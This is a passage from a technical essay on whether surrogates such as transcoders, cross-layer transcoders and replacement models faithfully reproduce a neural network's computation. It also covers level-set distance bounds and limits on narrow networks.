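For example, let f add two numbers by copying them into its hidden layer as (x₁, x₂) and summing the two units. If Q has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the hidden layer of g holds (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), and g outputs the first unit. Given the inputs 3 and 2, the hidden layers hold (3, 2) and (5, 1), and both networks output 5. Every set of outputs has the same preimage under f and g. But if we set the second hidden unit in each network to zero, f outputs 3 and g still outputs 5.

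Braun, Grant and Saxe worked out every hidden layer that such a network can have while still solving its task, and found almost no restriction. In one demonstration, the hidden activity for a set of items formed the shape of an elephant, but the network placed each item correctly in a hierarchy. They then altered a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits, so that its hidden activity for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. Its predicted class for every training image stayed the same.

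Networks that compute the same function in different ways can differ in how well they tolerate noise in their weights. Some changes, such as duplicating units, alter a ReLU network's internals but leave its function exactly as it was. Of four kinds of digit network altered in this way, three lost accuracy faster than the networks that came out of training when random noise was added to the weights. For linear networks, there is a proof that the solutions most robust to such noise must have hidden layers that reflect the structure of the task. Training may therefore favour some internals over others, but a network does not need those internals to perform well on new data.

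It is less clear that the two adding networks compute in different ways. They do on a literal reading of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, since their hidden values differ, but someone who knows Q can translate between them. Removing x₂ from the hidden layer of f corresponds to changing g's hidden values from (5, 1) to (3, 3), and both networks then output 3. Whoever builds a surrogate therefore has to specify how its internal values correspond to the original's. They can make the surrogate reproduce the original's internal values layer by layer, or they can learn a translation.

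### Transcoders and replacement models

Transcoders reproduce values that the original network computes. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in a text. Each layer adds to these numbers twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP block, a small feedforward network. The block's units, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, which makes the block hard to interpret. A transcoder is a much wider layer that learns to produce the block's output from the block's input while keeping most of its own units inactive. Researchers call the transcoder's units features and hope that each stands for one recognisable thing.

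Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training transcoders, write the computation as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where h is the block's input, z holds the activity of the features, and m̂ approximates the block's true output m. The activation σ is usually JumpReLU, which passes a number on unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise gives zero. Training minimises a sum of two terms. In *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, the sum for one block amounts to

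‖m̂ − m‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ zᵢ)

where dᵢ is the list of numbers that feature i adds to the output when its activity is 1, and λ and c are constants. The first term penalises errors. Each tanh in the second term is zero for an inactive feature and levels off at 1 for a strongly active one, so the sum roughly counts the active features.

Like the polynomials of Belrose and Rigg, a transcoder replaces a block with something easier to analyse, but it is meant to break the computation into readable parts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports training transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders, an earlier tool that reconstructs a layer's activity from that same activity. Besides describing what the activity contains, as a sparse autoencoder does,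 a transcoder describes what the block does with it.

A separate transcoder for each layer produces many near-duplicates, because similar features appear in layer after layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. The approximation for layer k then adds up contributions from every layer j up to k:

m̂ₖ = Σ W_dec(j→k) zⱼ + bₖ

Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

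Replacing every MLP block with its transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active at a time. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was deliberately hard, since it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a surrogate whose predictions differ from the original's half the time is a poor match by the standard of any of the earlier views.

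### An exact match on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore do most of their analysis on a local replacement model, which they build for a single prompt p:

1. Run the original on p and record its attention patterns, the output of every MLP block, and the divisors that the model uses to rescale its activity.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with transcoders, and hold the attention patterns and divisors at their recorded values.
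3. Add to each transcoder's output the error that it makes on p.

If h_p is the input that a block receives on this prompt, the replacement for the block computes

m̂(h) + [m(h_p) − m̂(h_p)]

When h = h_p, the two m̂ terms cancel and leave m(h_p), the original's output. The local model therefore matches the original exactly on p, regardless of how accurate the transcoders are. Even if a transcoder always output zero, the outputs would match, because the error term would supply the entire output. The match follows from how the model is built, so it is not evidence that the transcoders are accurate. It also holds only for p, because the error terms are constants computed for that prompt.

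In the two-bump example, matching f at one input guarantees little about other inputs. At x = 4.25, f is 0.3 and g is 0, so the error term is 0.3 and the local surrogate is g(x) + 0.3. This matches f at 4.25, but at x = 1 it gives 1.3 instead of 1. Even at 4.35, f has risen to 0.42 while the local surrogate is still 0.3. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local model to a Taylor approximation, which follows a function closely near one point. The comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at that point, while an error term corrects only the value.

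The construction does provide a readable account of the computation on p. With attention and rescaling fixed, each active feature affects the input of a later feature in proportion to its own activity. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows that run from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the output. The error terms appear as nodes with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

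Fixing the attention patterns also removes part of the explanation. One test prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph does not show this.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt through features alone. The completeness score, which gives partial credit, averages across nodes the share of each node's incoming influence that does not come directly from errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. Both scores use the size of each effect, regardless of its sign.

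Suppose a group of features supplies 80% of the influence on the output and an error node supplies the rest. Suppose also that those features receive 75% of their own input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The output has weight 1 and the group of features has weight 0.8, so the completeness score is

(1 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.78

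Errors multiply along a path, so long paths reduce the replacement score much more than the completeness score. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, whose paths tend to be longer. The completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. People usually study a pruned graph, which explains less. At the default setting, the pruned graph for another prompt had 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70.

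Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for the openly available language models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores are higher, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the method has improved. They also tried training directly for a high replacement score and found the results unstable.

For vision models, the main evidence is accuracy after the replacement. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, which matches images to descriptions. CLIP splits an image into patches and collects information from them in an extra position, the class token, which it uses to produce its answer. They replaced all 12 of CLIP's MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders, either at the class token alone or at every position.

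| Data set | Accuracy of original | Replaced at class token only | Replaced at every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.74% | 51.12% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 43.36% | 39.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.86% | 68.90% |

The transcoders explained about 90% of the variance in the blocks' outputs, averaged over layers, but their errors accumulated from one layer to the next. Replacing only the last two blocks at every position barely reduced accuracy. When the transcoders replaced blocks only at the class token, the figures were excellent, but the original blocks still processed every patch of the image, so most of the computation was not replaced.

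*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extends the method to FLUX.1, which generates images from text by removing noise in several steps. It too fixes the attention patterns and adds the transcoders' errors back, so the local model matches the original exactly on one prompt at one step. Each graph explains the activity of one feature at one position and step, not a whole image. Pruning left about a tenth of the connections and raised the average relative error of the explained sum by about four percentage points.

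### Good fit with a different mechanism

Both scores describe the replacement model, so a graph with no error nodes would score 1 on each even if the original model computed its answer differently.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can use a different mechanism from the original network within a single step. The paper also gives a good argument that transcoders cannot go very far wrong. Each one has to reproduce the original's state after a single step, and two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step could hardly be running different algorithms.

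In Olah's example, the original is one layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list, with two ReLUs per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

When the training lists are random, a transcoder finds these same ReLUs. Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated list p has a 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned a new feature of the form

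p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

which responds to p as a whole and outputs p. The original treats p like any other list. The transcoder memorised it because of the sparsity penalty, since one active feature costs less than three.

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the memorised feature reproduces p exactly. If we lower x₁ from 1 to 0.9, the first three outputs of the original become 0.9, 1 and 1, while those of the memorised feature all become 0.9. The memorised feature makes each of these outputs depend on all three inputs, which is a false explanation of the original.

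The error shows up in the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians:

‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²

Computing the full tables would take too much computation for a large model, but one can estimate the penalty by comparing how both layers respond to small changes in random directions. The penalty removed the memorised feature, but some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as very preliminary and doubts that a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly. When several features share the same neurons, the original layer's Jacobian contains small side effects that an explanation should leave out.

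Cross-layer transcoders can differ more from the original network's computation, because a feature can write the results of later steps directly. Suppose a network takes four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d, and outputs yes if a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first block checks each pair and its second block combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use first-layer features that detect whole patterns of the four inputs and write the output of both blocks. It gives the right answer on all 16 inputs and needs no error terms, so both of its scores are perfect even though it has no separate second step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows several steps collapsing into one in this way in a toy model that computes a logical function.

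The training loss helps explain why. For a cross-layer transcoder, ‖dᵢ‖ covers everything a feature writes to all layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has ‖dᵢ‖ = √2, or about 1.41. At activity 1, its penalty is tanh(1.41c), which is always less than the total penalty of 2 tanh(c) for two separate features. The shortcut therefore has a lower penalty unless it needs many extra features.

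### Comparison with the original's own neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski tested transcoders against a much simpler surrogate. They kept about 50 of the most active neurons in each MLP block and set the rest to zero. This worked badly on its own, but after they trained one linear map to correct each block's output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model with transcoders. The transcoders were still much better at reproducing the blocks' outputs, so some of what they reproduce evidently makes little difference to the model's predictions.

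The comparison of predictions is not quite even, because the linear map was trained directly for close predictions, whereas the usual transcoder loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. With 10 to 100 active units per token, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons and another did not.

More importantly, they found that many features in 13 openly available transcoders read and write almost the same directions as a single neuron in the original network. In late layers, these "neuron features" typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. For Google's Gemma models, the share rose from 58% in the smallest to 83% in the largest. Neuron features also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoders' Jacobians and those of the original blocks.

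The other features depended heavily on the random start of training. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features had a close match in a second training run, compared with only about 2,200 of the remaining 24,000 or so. The pattern is weaker in the widest transcoder, which has a million features. Slightly more than half of its recurring features were not neuron features, though these were active much less often.

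If two training runs explain the same block with different features, at most one run can be describing the block's own units. The other features can still be useful. Many transcoder features each responded to a particular two-word phrase, which almost no single neuron did, and the original may represent such phrases by combining neurons. But a feature that is easy to read and improves the fit may still correspond to nothing the original computes.

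### Making the same change in both models

A more direct test is to change an internal value in the original, make the corresponding change in the surrogate, and compare the direction and size of the resulting changes, Δf and Δg, in activity at some later layer. The error terms are the same before and after the change, so they cancel when we subtract and cannot create agreement.

Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on their local replacement model. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between Δf and Δg was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Even with the best scaling, a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of the squared change unexplained. Agreement was much worse several layers later, especially in the size of the changes. The graphs were still informative about which features matter. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation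 of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested particular explanations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. They reversed the features for the final 6 of 36 in the original model. The path for the last digit weakened, the paths for size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the graph, since the tens digit stayed the same and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the final 9 of 59 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92.

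Such tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention fixed, changing a feature will almost certainly affect the features it connects to directly, so only the later effects are a real test. The team usually changed several features together and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

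Interventions can detect differences that no preimage check on outputs can. The two adding networks accept the same inputs at every threshold, but setting one hidden unit to zero distinguishes them. The collapsed logical network also passes every preimage check, but if we erase the result "a differs from b" between the two blocks, the original can no longer output yes, while the surrogate still does. Interventions on a few prompts with fixed attention would, however, be unlikely to find a rare region like the second bump. A preimage check is better suited to finding such regions because it covers many inputs.

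### Sparse models with bridges

The other way to establish which internal values correspond is to learn a translation between the two networks. Gao and colleagues did this in 2025 with bridges between their sparse language models and existing dense ones. Their surrogate is a complete transformer, so its attention can be studied too, whereas an attribution graph takes attention patterns as given.

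A bridge also allows an intervention test between models with different internals. One can change a readable value in the sparse model, use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, and see whether the dense model responds in the same way. The two adding networks pass this test with the matrix Q, which is a perfect bridge between them.

But the more a bridge can compute, the weaker its success is as evidence about the sparse model. A flexible bridge could take a state that merely preserves the prompt and calculate the dense model's state from it, so the computation that the sparse model is supposed to explain would happen in the bridge. Using simple bridges, such as linear ones, limits this problem. As of November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists the fidelity of such stand-ins among the field's open problems.

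### Partial surrogates as a source of hypotheses

Supporters of replacement models reply that people can use a surrogate without believing all of it. Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as a source of specific hypotheses, such as that one feature activates another and so makes a certain word more likely, and then test these on the original network. Bastani and colleagues used their tree for diabetes risk in the same way. A wrong hypothesis takes some time to test, but the surrogate is still useful if enough of the others are right.

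Mazur and colleagues show how to do this carefully. They inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, keeping a graph if it suggested something testable, whether or not the test later succeeded. For ten of their experiments, annotators compared images made with and without the intervention, not knowing which was which. In one experiment, they tried to correct the model's bias towards a particular colour for an object. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also ruined the object less often than changing features chosen because they tend to be active together.

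This is good evidence that the graphs help people find effective interventions, but it doesn't show that a graph describes the whole mechanism. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction by grading claims about features on six levels. A feature may be recoverable from a network's activity, or be part of a working substitute for a layer, without being part of the causal explanation of what the network does.

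The reply is weakest when the surrogate yields no hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where the model refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders learn from typical text and fit unusual prompts badly, and an attacker is likely to use unusual prompts.

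## Do close outputs imply close level sets?

Most reports on surrogates give an error in the outputs, but a preimage check compares sets of inputs, and a small output error doesn't guarantee that those sets are similar. If the original network f outputs 0.5 everywhere and the surrogate g outputs 0.499 everywhere, their uniform error is only 0.001, yet at a threshold of 0.5, f accepts every input and g accepts none. This happens because both functions are flat, so a tiny change in output can change the accepted set completely. If g is steep wherever its output is near the threshold, a small error guarantees close level sets, and we can calculate how close.

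### Two distances between sets

The Hausdorff distance between two sets A and B is

D_H(A, B) = max { largest dist(a, B) for a in A, largest dist(b, A) for b in B }

where dist(a, B) is the distance from the point a to the nearest point of B. To compute it, find the point of A that is farthest from B, then the point of B that is farthest from A, and take the larger of the two distances. Chen, Genovese and Wasserman (2015), in *Density Level Sets*, use this distance to measure the error in an estimated level set.

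The volume of disagreement is the volume of the inputs that belong to exactly one of the two sets. If some inputs are more common than others, the natural measure to use instead is the probability that an input belongs to exactly one set.

Two sets can be close by one measure and far apart by the other. In the two-bump example at a threshold of 0.5, the sets accepted by f and g differ by a volume of only 1/6, but their Hausdorff distance is about 3.08, because the input 4.583 is that far from the nearest input g accepts. The reverse can happen when inputs have many dimensions. In the 784-dimensional space of digit images, two balls with the same centre and radii of 1 and 0.99 have a Hausdorff distance of 0.01, but the smaller ball has only 0.04% of the larger one's volume, since 0.99 to the power 784 is about 0.0004. An auditor looking for stray regions needs the Hausdorff distance, and someone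 who wants to know how often two classifiers will differ in use needs the probability.

### Following the slope

Inclusions from pointwise bounds leave a margin in the outputs, and it takes a further step to turn this into a distance between inputs. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, show what is missing. They design a type of network whose preimages are unions of ellipsoids. For any continuous f on a closed and bounded region, and any ε above zero, they prove that some network g of this type has a uniform error below ε and satisfies, for every level s at once,

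{x : f(x) ≤ s} ⊆ {x : g(x) ≤ s} ⊆ {x : f(x) ≤ s + ε}

They describe this as approximating the whole family of preimages arbitrarily well. That is true in the limit, because the outer set shrinks to the inner one as ε goes to zero, but for a given ε the outer set may be much larger. For example, if f equals 0.01 on half of the region, then with s = 0 and ε = 0.02 that half belongs to the outer set but not to the inner one.

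The missing quantity is the slope of g, meaning the rate at which its output changes per unit of distance in the steepest direction. For a smooth function this is the length of the gradient, ‖∇g‖. Suppose the uniform error is at most ε, and the slope of g is at least m wherever g's output is within ε of c. Then, as long as the walks described below stay inside the region,

D_H({f = c}, {g = c}) ≤ ε/m

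The proof has to cover both directions of the Hausdorff distance.

First, start at an input x where f(x) = c. Since the error is at most ε, g(x) is within ε of c. Suppose it is above c. Walk downhill on g, always in the steepest direction, along the path

γ′(t) = −∇g(γ(t)) / ‖∇g(γ(t))‖²

*Neural Geometry for PDEs* (Karki, Krishnamurthy and Ganapathysubramanian, 2026) uses this path in a related proof. The path moves at speed 1/‖∇g‖, so g falls by exactly 1 per unit of time and reaches c after a time of at most ε. Since the speed is never more than 1/m, the path reaches g's level set within a distance of ε/m. If g(x) is below c, the path goes uphill instead.

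From an input y where g(y) = c, we can walk uphill until g reaches c + ε. At that point f is at least c, because f is at most ε below g. We can also walk downhill from y until g reaches c − ε, where f is at most c. The two walks form one continuous path. Since f is continuous, it equals c somewhere on this path, and every point of the path is within ε/m of y.

With ε = 0.05 and m = 1, the level sets are within 0.05 of each other. With m = 0.1, the same output error allows them to be up to 0.5 apart. These limits can't be improved. For example, if g(x) = 0.1x and f(x) = 0.1x + 0.05, the level sets of f lie exactly 0.5 to the left of those of g.

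The argument uses only the slope of the surrogate g, which helps because g is the simpler network. Karki and colleagues study networks that represent a shape's surface as the level set at zero. Their bound divides ε by the smaller of the two functions' slopes and adds a term proportional to ε². The ε² term appears because they move in a straight line, along which the slope can change, instead of following the gradient. They tested the bound on a network trained to output the signed distance to a circle, a function with slope 1. At four stages between 1,000 and 15,000 training steps, the measured Hausdorff distance was below the predicted limit.

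### Where the slope bound fails

The surrogate in the two-bump example breaks the slope condition. The uniform error is 0.6, so for c = 0.5 the condition applies wherever g is between −0.1 and 1.1, which is everywhere. But g is flat from 2 to 6, so m is 0 and ε/m is infinite. If the second bump were only 0.4 high, the condition would apply where g is between 0.1 and 0.9. The slope is 1 throughout those stretches, so the bound would guarantee a distance of at most 0.4. (The actual distance would be zero, since the lower bump never reaches the threshold.)

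It isn't enough for g to be steep near its own level set. Chen and colleagues assume that the slope exceeds some fixed positive number within some distance of the level set, which is true of a smooth function unless its gradient is zero somewhere on that set. The one-bump surrogate meets a similar condition, with slope 1 around its two crossings at 0.5 and 1.5. The region it misses is elsewhere, where g is flat and its output is still within ε of the threshold. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases by also requiring the two functions to be sufficiently close.

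Their theorem shows that if two smooth functions are close enough in their values and in their first and second derivatives, each point on one level set has exactly one partner on the other. The slope bound doesn't guarantee this, because closeness in value alone permits extra crossings. For example, let g(x) = x and f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(100x). The two functions differ by at most 0.05 and g has slope 1, so their level sets at 0 are within 0.05 of each other. But g is zero at one point and f is zero at five. An auditor can use the slope bound to find where the boundary of an accepted region must lie, but not how many times the output crosses the threshold there.

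The proof also needs f to be continuous, since otherwise f could jump over c without equalling it. ReLU networks are always continuous. A decision tree's output is constant on each leaf, so its slope there is zero and the bound is useless for surrogates such as TREPAN's.

The walks must also stay within the region where the error bound holds. On the interval from 0 to 1, let g(x) = x and f(x) = x + 0.05. At c = 0, g has a level set at the edge of the interval, while f has none because its crossing at −0.05 lies outside. Requiring a margin of ε/m between g's level set and the edge excludes such cases. *Curves of Descent* (Drusvyatskiy, Ioffe and Lewis, 2012) contains a result that makes this requirement precise. Suppose α is a target output below g(x), and g's downhill slope is at least m at every input within distance K of x whose output lies between α and g(x). If g(x) − α is less than Km,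 then some input within (g(x) − α)/m of x has an output of at most α. For ε = 0.05 and m = 0.1, it is therefore enough to check the slope out to slightly more than 0.5 from each starting point.

Drusvyatskiy and colleagues also define slope as the fastest rate at which the output falls as one moves away from a point. This definition works at the kinks of a ReLU network, where there is no gradient. At x = 0, the slope of |x| is zero, although the gradient has length 1 on both sides. A program that reads gradients off the linear pieces would report m = 1 and miss the zero slope. If the original is f(x) = |x| + 0.05 and the surrogate is g(x) = |x|, then at c = 0 the surrogate has a level set and the original has none.

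A safe rule at a kink is to use the shortest weighted average of the gradients that meet there. The function |x₁| + 0.5x₂ has gradients (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5) on either side of the line x₁ = 0, each of length 1.12. Their midpoint, (0, 0.5), has length 0.5, which is the fastest rate of descent from the kink. The bound for ε = 0.05 is then 0.1 instead of 0.045. Karki and colleagues exclude ordinary ReLU networks because their method for solving physical equations needs surfaces without creases, but the distance bound alone doesn't require them.

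### When only the average error is known

Most surrogates are reported with a mean squared error, not a uniform error. A nonzero mean squared error, however small, does not bound the Hausdorff distance. If we keep the second bump 0.6 high but make it 0.01 wide, the mean squared error over the range falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, but the Hausdorff distance between the sets accepted at 0.5 is still 3 units.

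An average error does limit the probability of disagreement. If f and g disagree about an input x at threshold c, then c lies between f(x) and g(x), so the gap between the outputs is at least as large as the distance from g(x) to c. Choose any positive number t. Each disagreement then belongs to one of two groups. Either g(x) is within t of the threshold, or it is farther away and the gap between f(x) and g(x) exceeds t. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a gap larger than t can occur, because each such gap contributes more than t² to the squared error. Adding the two probabilities gives

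P(disagreement at c) ≤ P(|g − c| ≤ t) + E|f − g|² / t²

where E|f − g|² is the mean squared error. The first term depends only on g and on the inputs expected in use.

This bound is weak unless the error is very small. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.1. With t = 0.2, the second term is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. If g's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the first term is 0.4, for a total of 0.65. Lowering t shrinks the first term but increases the second, and no value of t gives a noticeably smaller total. For evenly spread outputs, the best total is three times the cube root of the mean squared error, so cutting the bound by a factor of 10 requires cutting the mean squared error by a factor of 1,000.

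In the two-bump example, the best choice of t gives a limit of 39%, while the actual disagreement is 2.8%. The limit is loose but valid, whereas the slope bound gives no limit there.

The bound is much tighter if g's outputs are rarely near the threshold c. If they are never within 0.4 of c, then setting t = 0.4 makes the first term zero, and a mean squared error of 0.01 limits disagreement to 6.25%. Statisticians call the assumption that outputs are rarely near the threshold a margin assumption. In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) study classifiers that estimate a function from data and then apply a threshold to it, as one does when using g to predict f's decisions. Under a margin assumption, they construct such classifiers whose excess error falls faster than 1/n as the number of examples n grows.

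Someone who can query f will get a more accurate answer by counting disagreements on a sample than by using any such bound. The bound is for readers who have a published surrogate's mean squared error but no access to the original. If the original's outputs have a variance of 1 and the surrogate explains 95% of it, the error is 0.05, and the second term is 0.2 even at t = 0.5.

### What the convergence theorems promise

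Several published theorems prove that level sets become close without any condition on slope. They apply to a sequence of surrogates whose error shrinks to zero, and they guarantee only that the sets eventually become close.

*Sublevel Set Approximation in The Hausdorff and Volume Metric* (Jones, 2023) proves two of these theorems for sets of inputs with low outputs. Reversing the signs gives the versions for accepted inputs. *Level sets of depth measures and central dispersion in abstract spaces* (Cholaquidis, Fraiman and Moreno, 2021) restates two others, by Molchanov in 1998 and by Cuevas and colleagues in 2006.

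| Theorem | Error that shrinks to zero | Main further conditions | What shrinks to zero as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theorem of Jones | Largest gap, with g never above f | Closed and bounded region; accepting means scoring strictly above c | Hausdorff distance between accepted sets |
| Second theorem of Jones | Average gap, with g never above f | Region of finite volume; accepting means scoring strictly above c | Volume of disagreement |
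| Molchanov, in Cholaquidis and colleagues | Largest gap, in either direction | Continuous functions; higher scores arbitrarily close to every input that scores exactly c | Hausdorff distance between accepted sets |
| Cuevas and others, in Cholaquidis and colleagues | Largest gap, in either direction | Continuous functions; both higher and lower scores arbitrarily close to every boundary point | Hausdorff distance between the boundaries of accepted sets |

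The first theorem doesn't need a slope because every accepted input clears the threshold by some margin. In a bounded region, we can pick finitely many accepted inputs so that every other accepted input is near one of them. Once the error is smaller than the smallest margin among these inputs, g accepts all of them. The argument doesn't show how small that margin is, so the theorem gives no rate.

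In the two-bump example, f reaches 0.6 at x = 4.5, which is 0.1 above the threshold of 0.5. Any surrogate with a uniform error below 0.1 must therefore also accept 4.5. If the peak height were 0.501, the error would have to be below 0.001 to guarantee this. Someone who doesn't know about the second bump can't tell which of these bounds applies.

Jones shows with counterexamples that the conditions matter. Let f be 1 between 1 and 2 and zero elsewhere on the range from −10 to 10, and accept every input that scores above zero. A surrogate that is too high by 1/d everywhere accepts the whole range, however large d is. The accepted sets therefore stay 11 units apart as the error shrinks to zero. For an unbounded region, let f(x) = e⁻ˣ for all x ≥ 0, with the same threshold. The original accepts everything, but a surrogate that is too low by 0.001 everywhere accepts only inputs up to about 6.9.

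Another counterexample is the most relevant to ReLU networks, which often have flat stretches. If accepting means scoring at least c, and f equals c across a plateau, a surrogate that is lower by any amount rejects the whole plateau. The two-bump network has such plateaus at zero, covering half the range from 0 to 6. With a threshold of zero it accepts every input, and lowering its output by 0.001 makes it reject slightly more than half of them. Cholaquidis and colleagues note that the volume of disagreement does vanish if the level set itself has no volume, a condition the plateau also violates.

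These theorems are reassuring if the surrogate can be improved repeatedly, but judging a single surrogate with a given error requires an explicit bound, such as ε/m.

### Regions that a narrow surrogate cannot enclose

So far we have taken the surrogate's error as given, but some surrogates can't achieve a small error because their architecture restricts the shape of their level sets. For instance, networks whose hidden layers are no wider than the input can't reproduce a bounded connected component of a level set, such as a closed curve around an isolated region of accepted inputs.

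The proof in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, for two or more inputs, has three steps:

1. Give every hidden layer exactly n units, where n is the number of inputs, by adding idle units if necessary. Then change the weights very slightly so that each layer's linear map is invertible, and replace the flat half of each ReLU with a very gentle slope. On any bounded region, these changes can alter the output as little as we like.
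2. The hidden layers together now map different inputs to different points of an n-dimensional space, without tearing or folding it. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so its level sets there are flat sheets. Mapping a sheet back to the input space gives a level set that has no edge. If it were bounded, it would correspond to a piece of the sheet that is closed, bounded and yet without an edge, and a flat sheet has no such piece. The level set must run off to infinity.
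3. Suppose f has a bounded piece of level set at c. Build a fence around it on which f differs from c by at least some amount η. Take a network g with an error below η/2, and start from a point on the enclosed piece. The level set of g through that point runs off to infinity, so it crosses the fence. At the crossing, g has the same value as at the start, which is within η/2 of c, and f is within η/2 of g. So f is within η of c, which contradicts the choice of the fence.

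Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder prove a similar result for whole decision regions in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018). Every connected piece of a region that such a network assigns to one class extends to infinity, so any piece that enters a box reaches the box's boundary. They show that no narrow network comes within 1/2 of a function that equals −1 at the centre of a box and 1 on its boundary. The same argument rules out any uniform error below 1, since a network that close would be negative at the centre and positive all along the boundary. If the function stays between −1 and 1, a network that always outputs 0 has an error of exactly 1, so no narrow surrogate, however deep, does better than that constant.

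A surrogate can still do well on average when its level sets are far from the true ones. The paper on deep, skinny networks gives an example in the plane, with one class in the centre and the other in a ring around it. A network with six hidden layers of two units each drew a boundary that almost closed around the centre but left a neck leading out past the data. A network with one hidden layer of three units drew a closed loop. The neck may contain few inputs, so the volume of disagreement can be small, but the Hausdorff distance is at least the distance from the true region to the edge of the box.

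Test accuracy may not reveal the limit either. Beise and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of various widths on 784-pixel images of digits and found no change in accuracy at a width of 784. Someone who judges surrogates only by data can reasonably ignore the limit here. But a surrogate for these images with 100 units per layer cannot represent a region of accepted images surrounded by rejected ones, so someone studying it would wrongly conclude that every accepted region of the original reaches the edge of the space.

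One extra unit per layer removes the obstacle for a network with a single output. Hanin and Sellke showed that ReLU networks of width n + 1 can approximate every continuous function of n inputs if they are deep enough, and that a width of n + m is enough for m outputs. *The Minimal Width of Neural Networks and Immersions of Real Projective Space* (Chu and Weinkove, October 2026) proved that n + m is also necessary when n is 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8 and m is between 1 and n. A surrogate design that has to work for every continuous function with eight inputs and three outputs therefore needs a width of 11, rather than the 9 that one extra unit would give.

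Their argument generalises one for n = m = 2, which uses a function that wraps one circle twice around another. A network of width 3 that approximated this function would give a closed loop that goes twice around the surface of a tube without crossing itself, which is impossible. The list of dimensions is unusual because, for topological reasons, the higher-dimensional version of the double wrapping exists only in those cases. For most other combinations of n and m, the minimal width is still unknown. Chu and Weinkove don't expect it to be n + m for every m up to n, and that formula is known to fail when m is more than 2n and n is at least 2. A design needs these widths to handle every function, but a particular original may need less.

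### The same level sets with different outputs

The implication fails in the other direction too. Suppose that g(x) = h(f(x)), where h is a strictly increasing function. Then

{x : g(x) = h(c)} = {x : f(x) = c}

for every c. The two networks have exactly the same collection of level sets, but with different values attached. If g is the cube of f, for instance, the set where f equals 0.5 is the set where g equals 0.125. The outputs can be as far apart as we like, since h could also multiply everything by a million.

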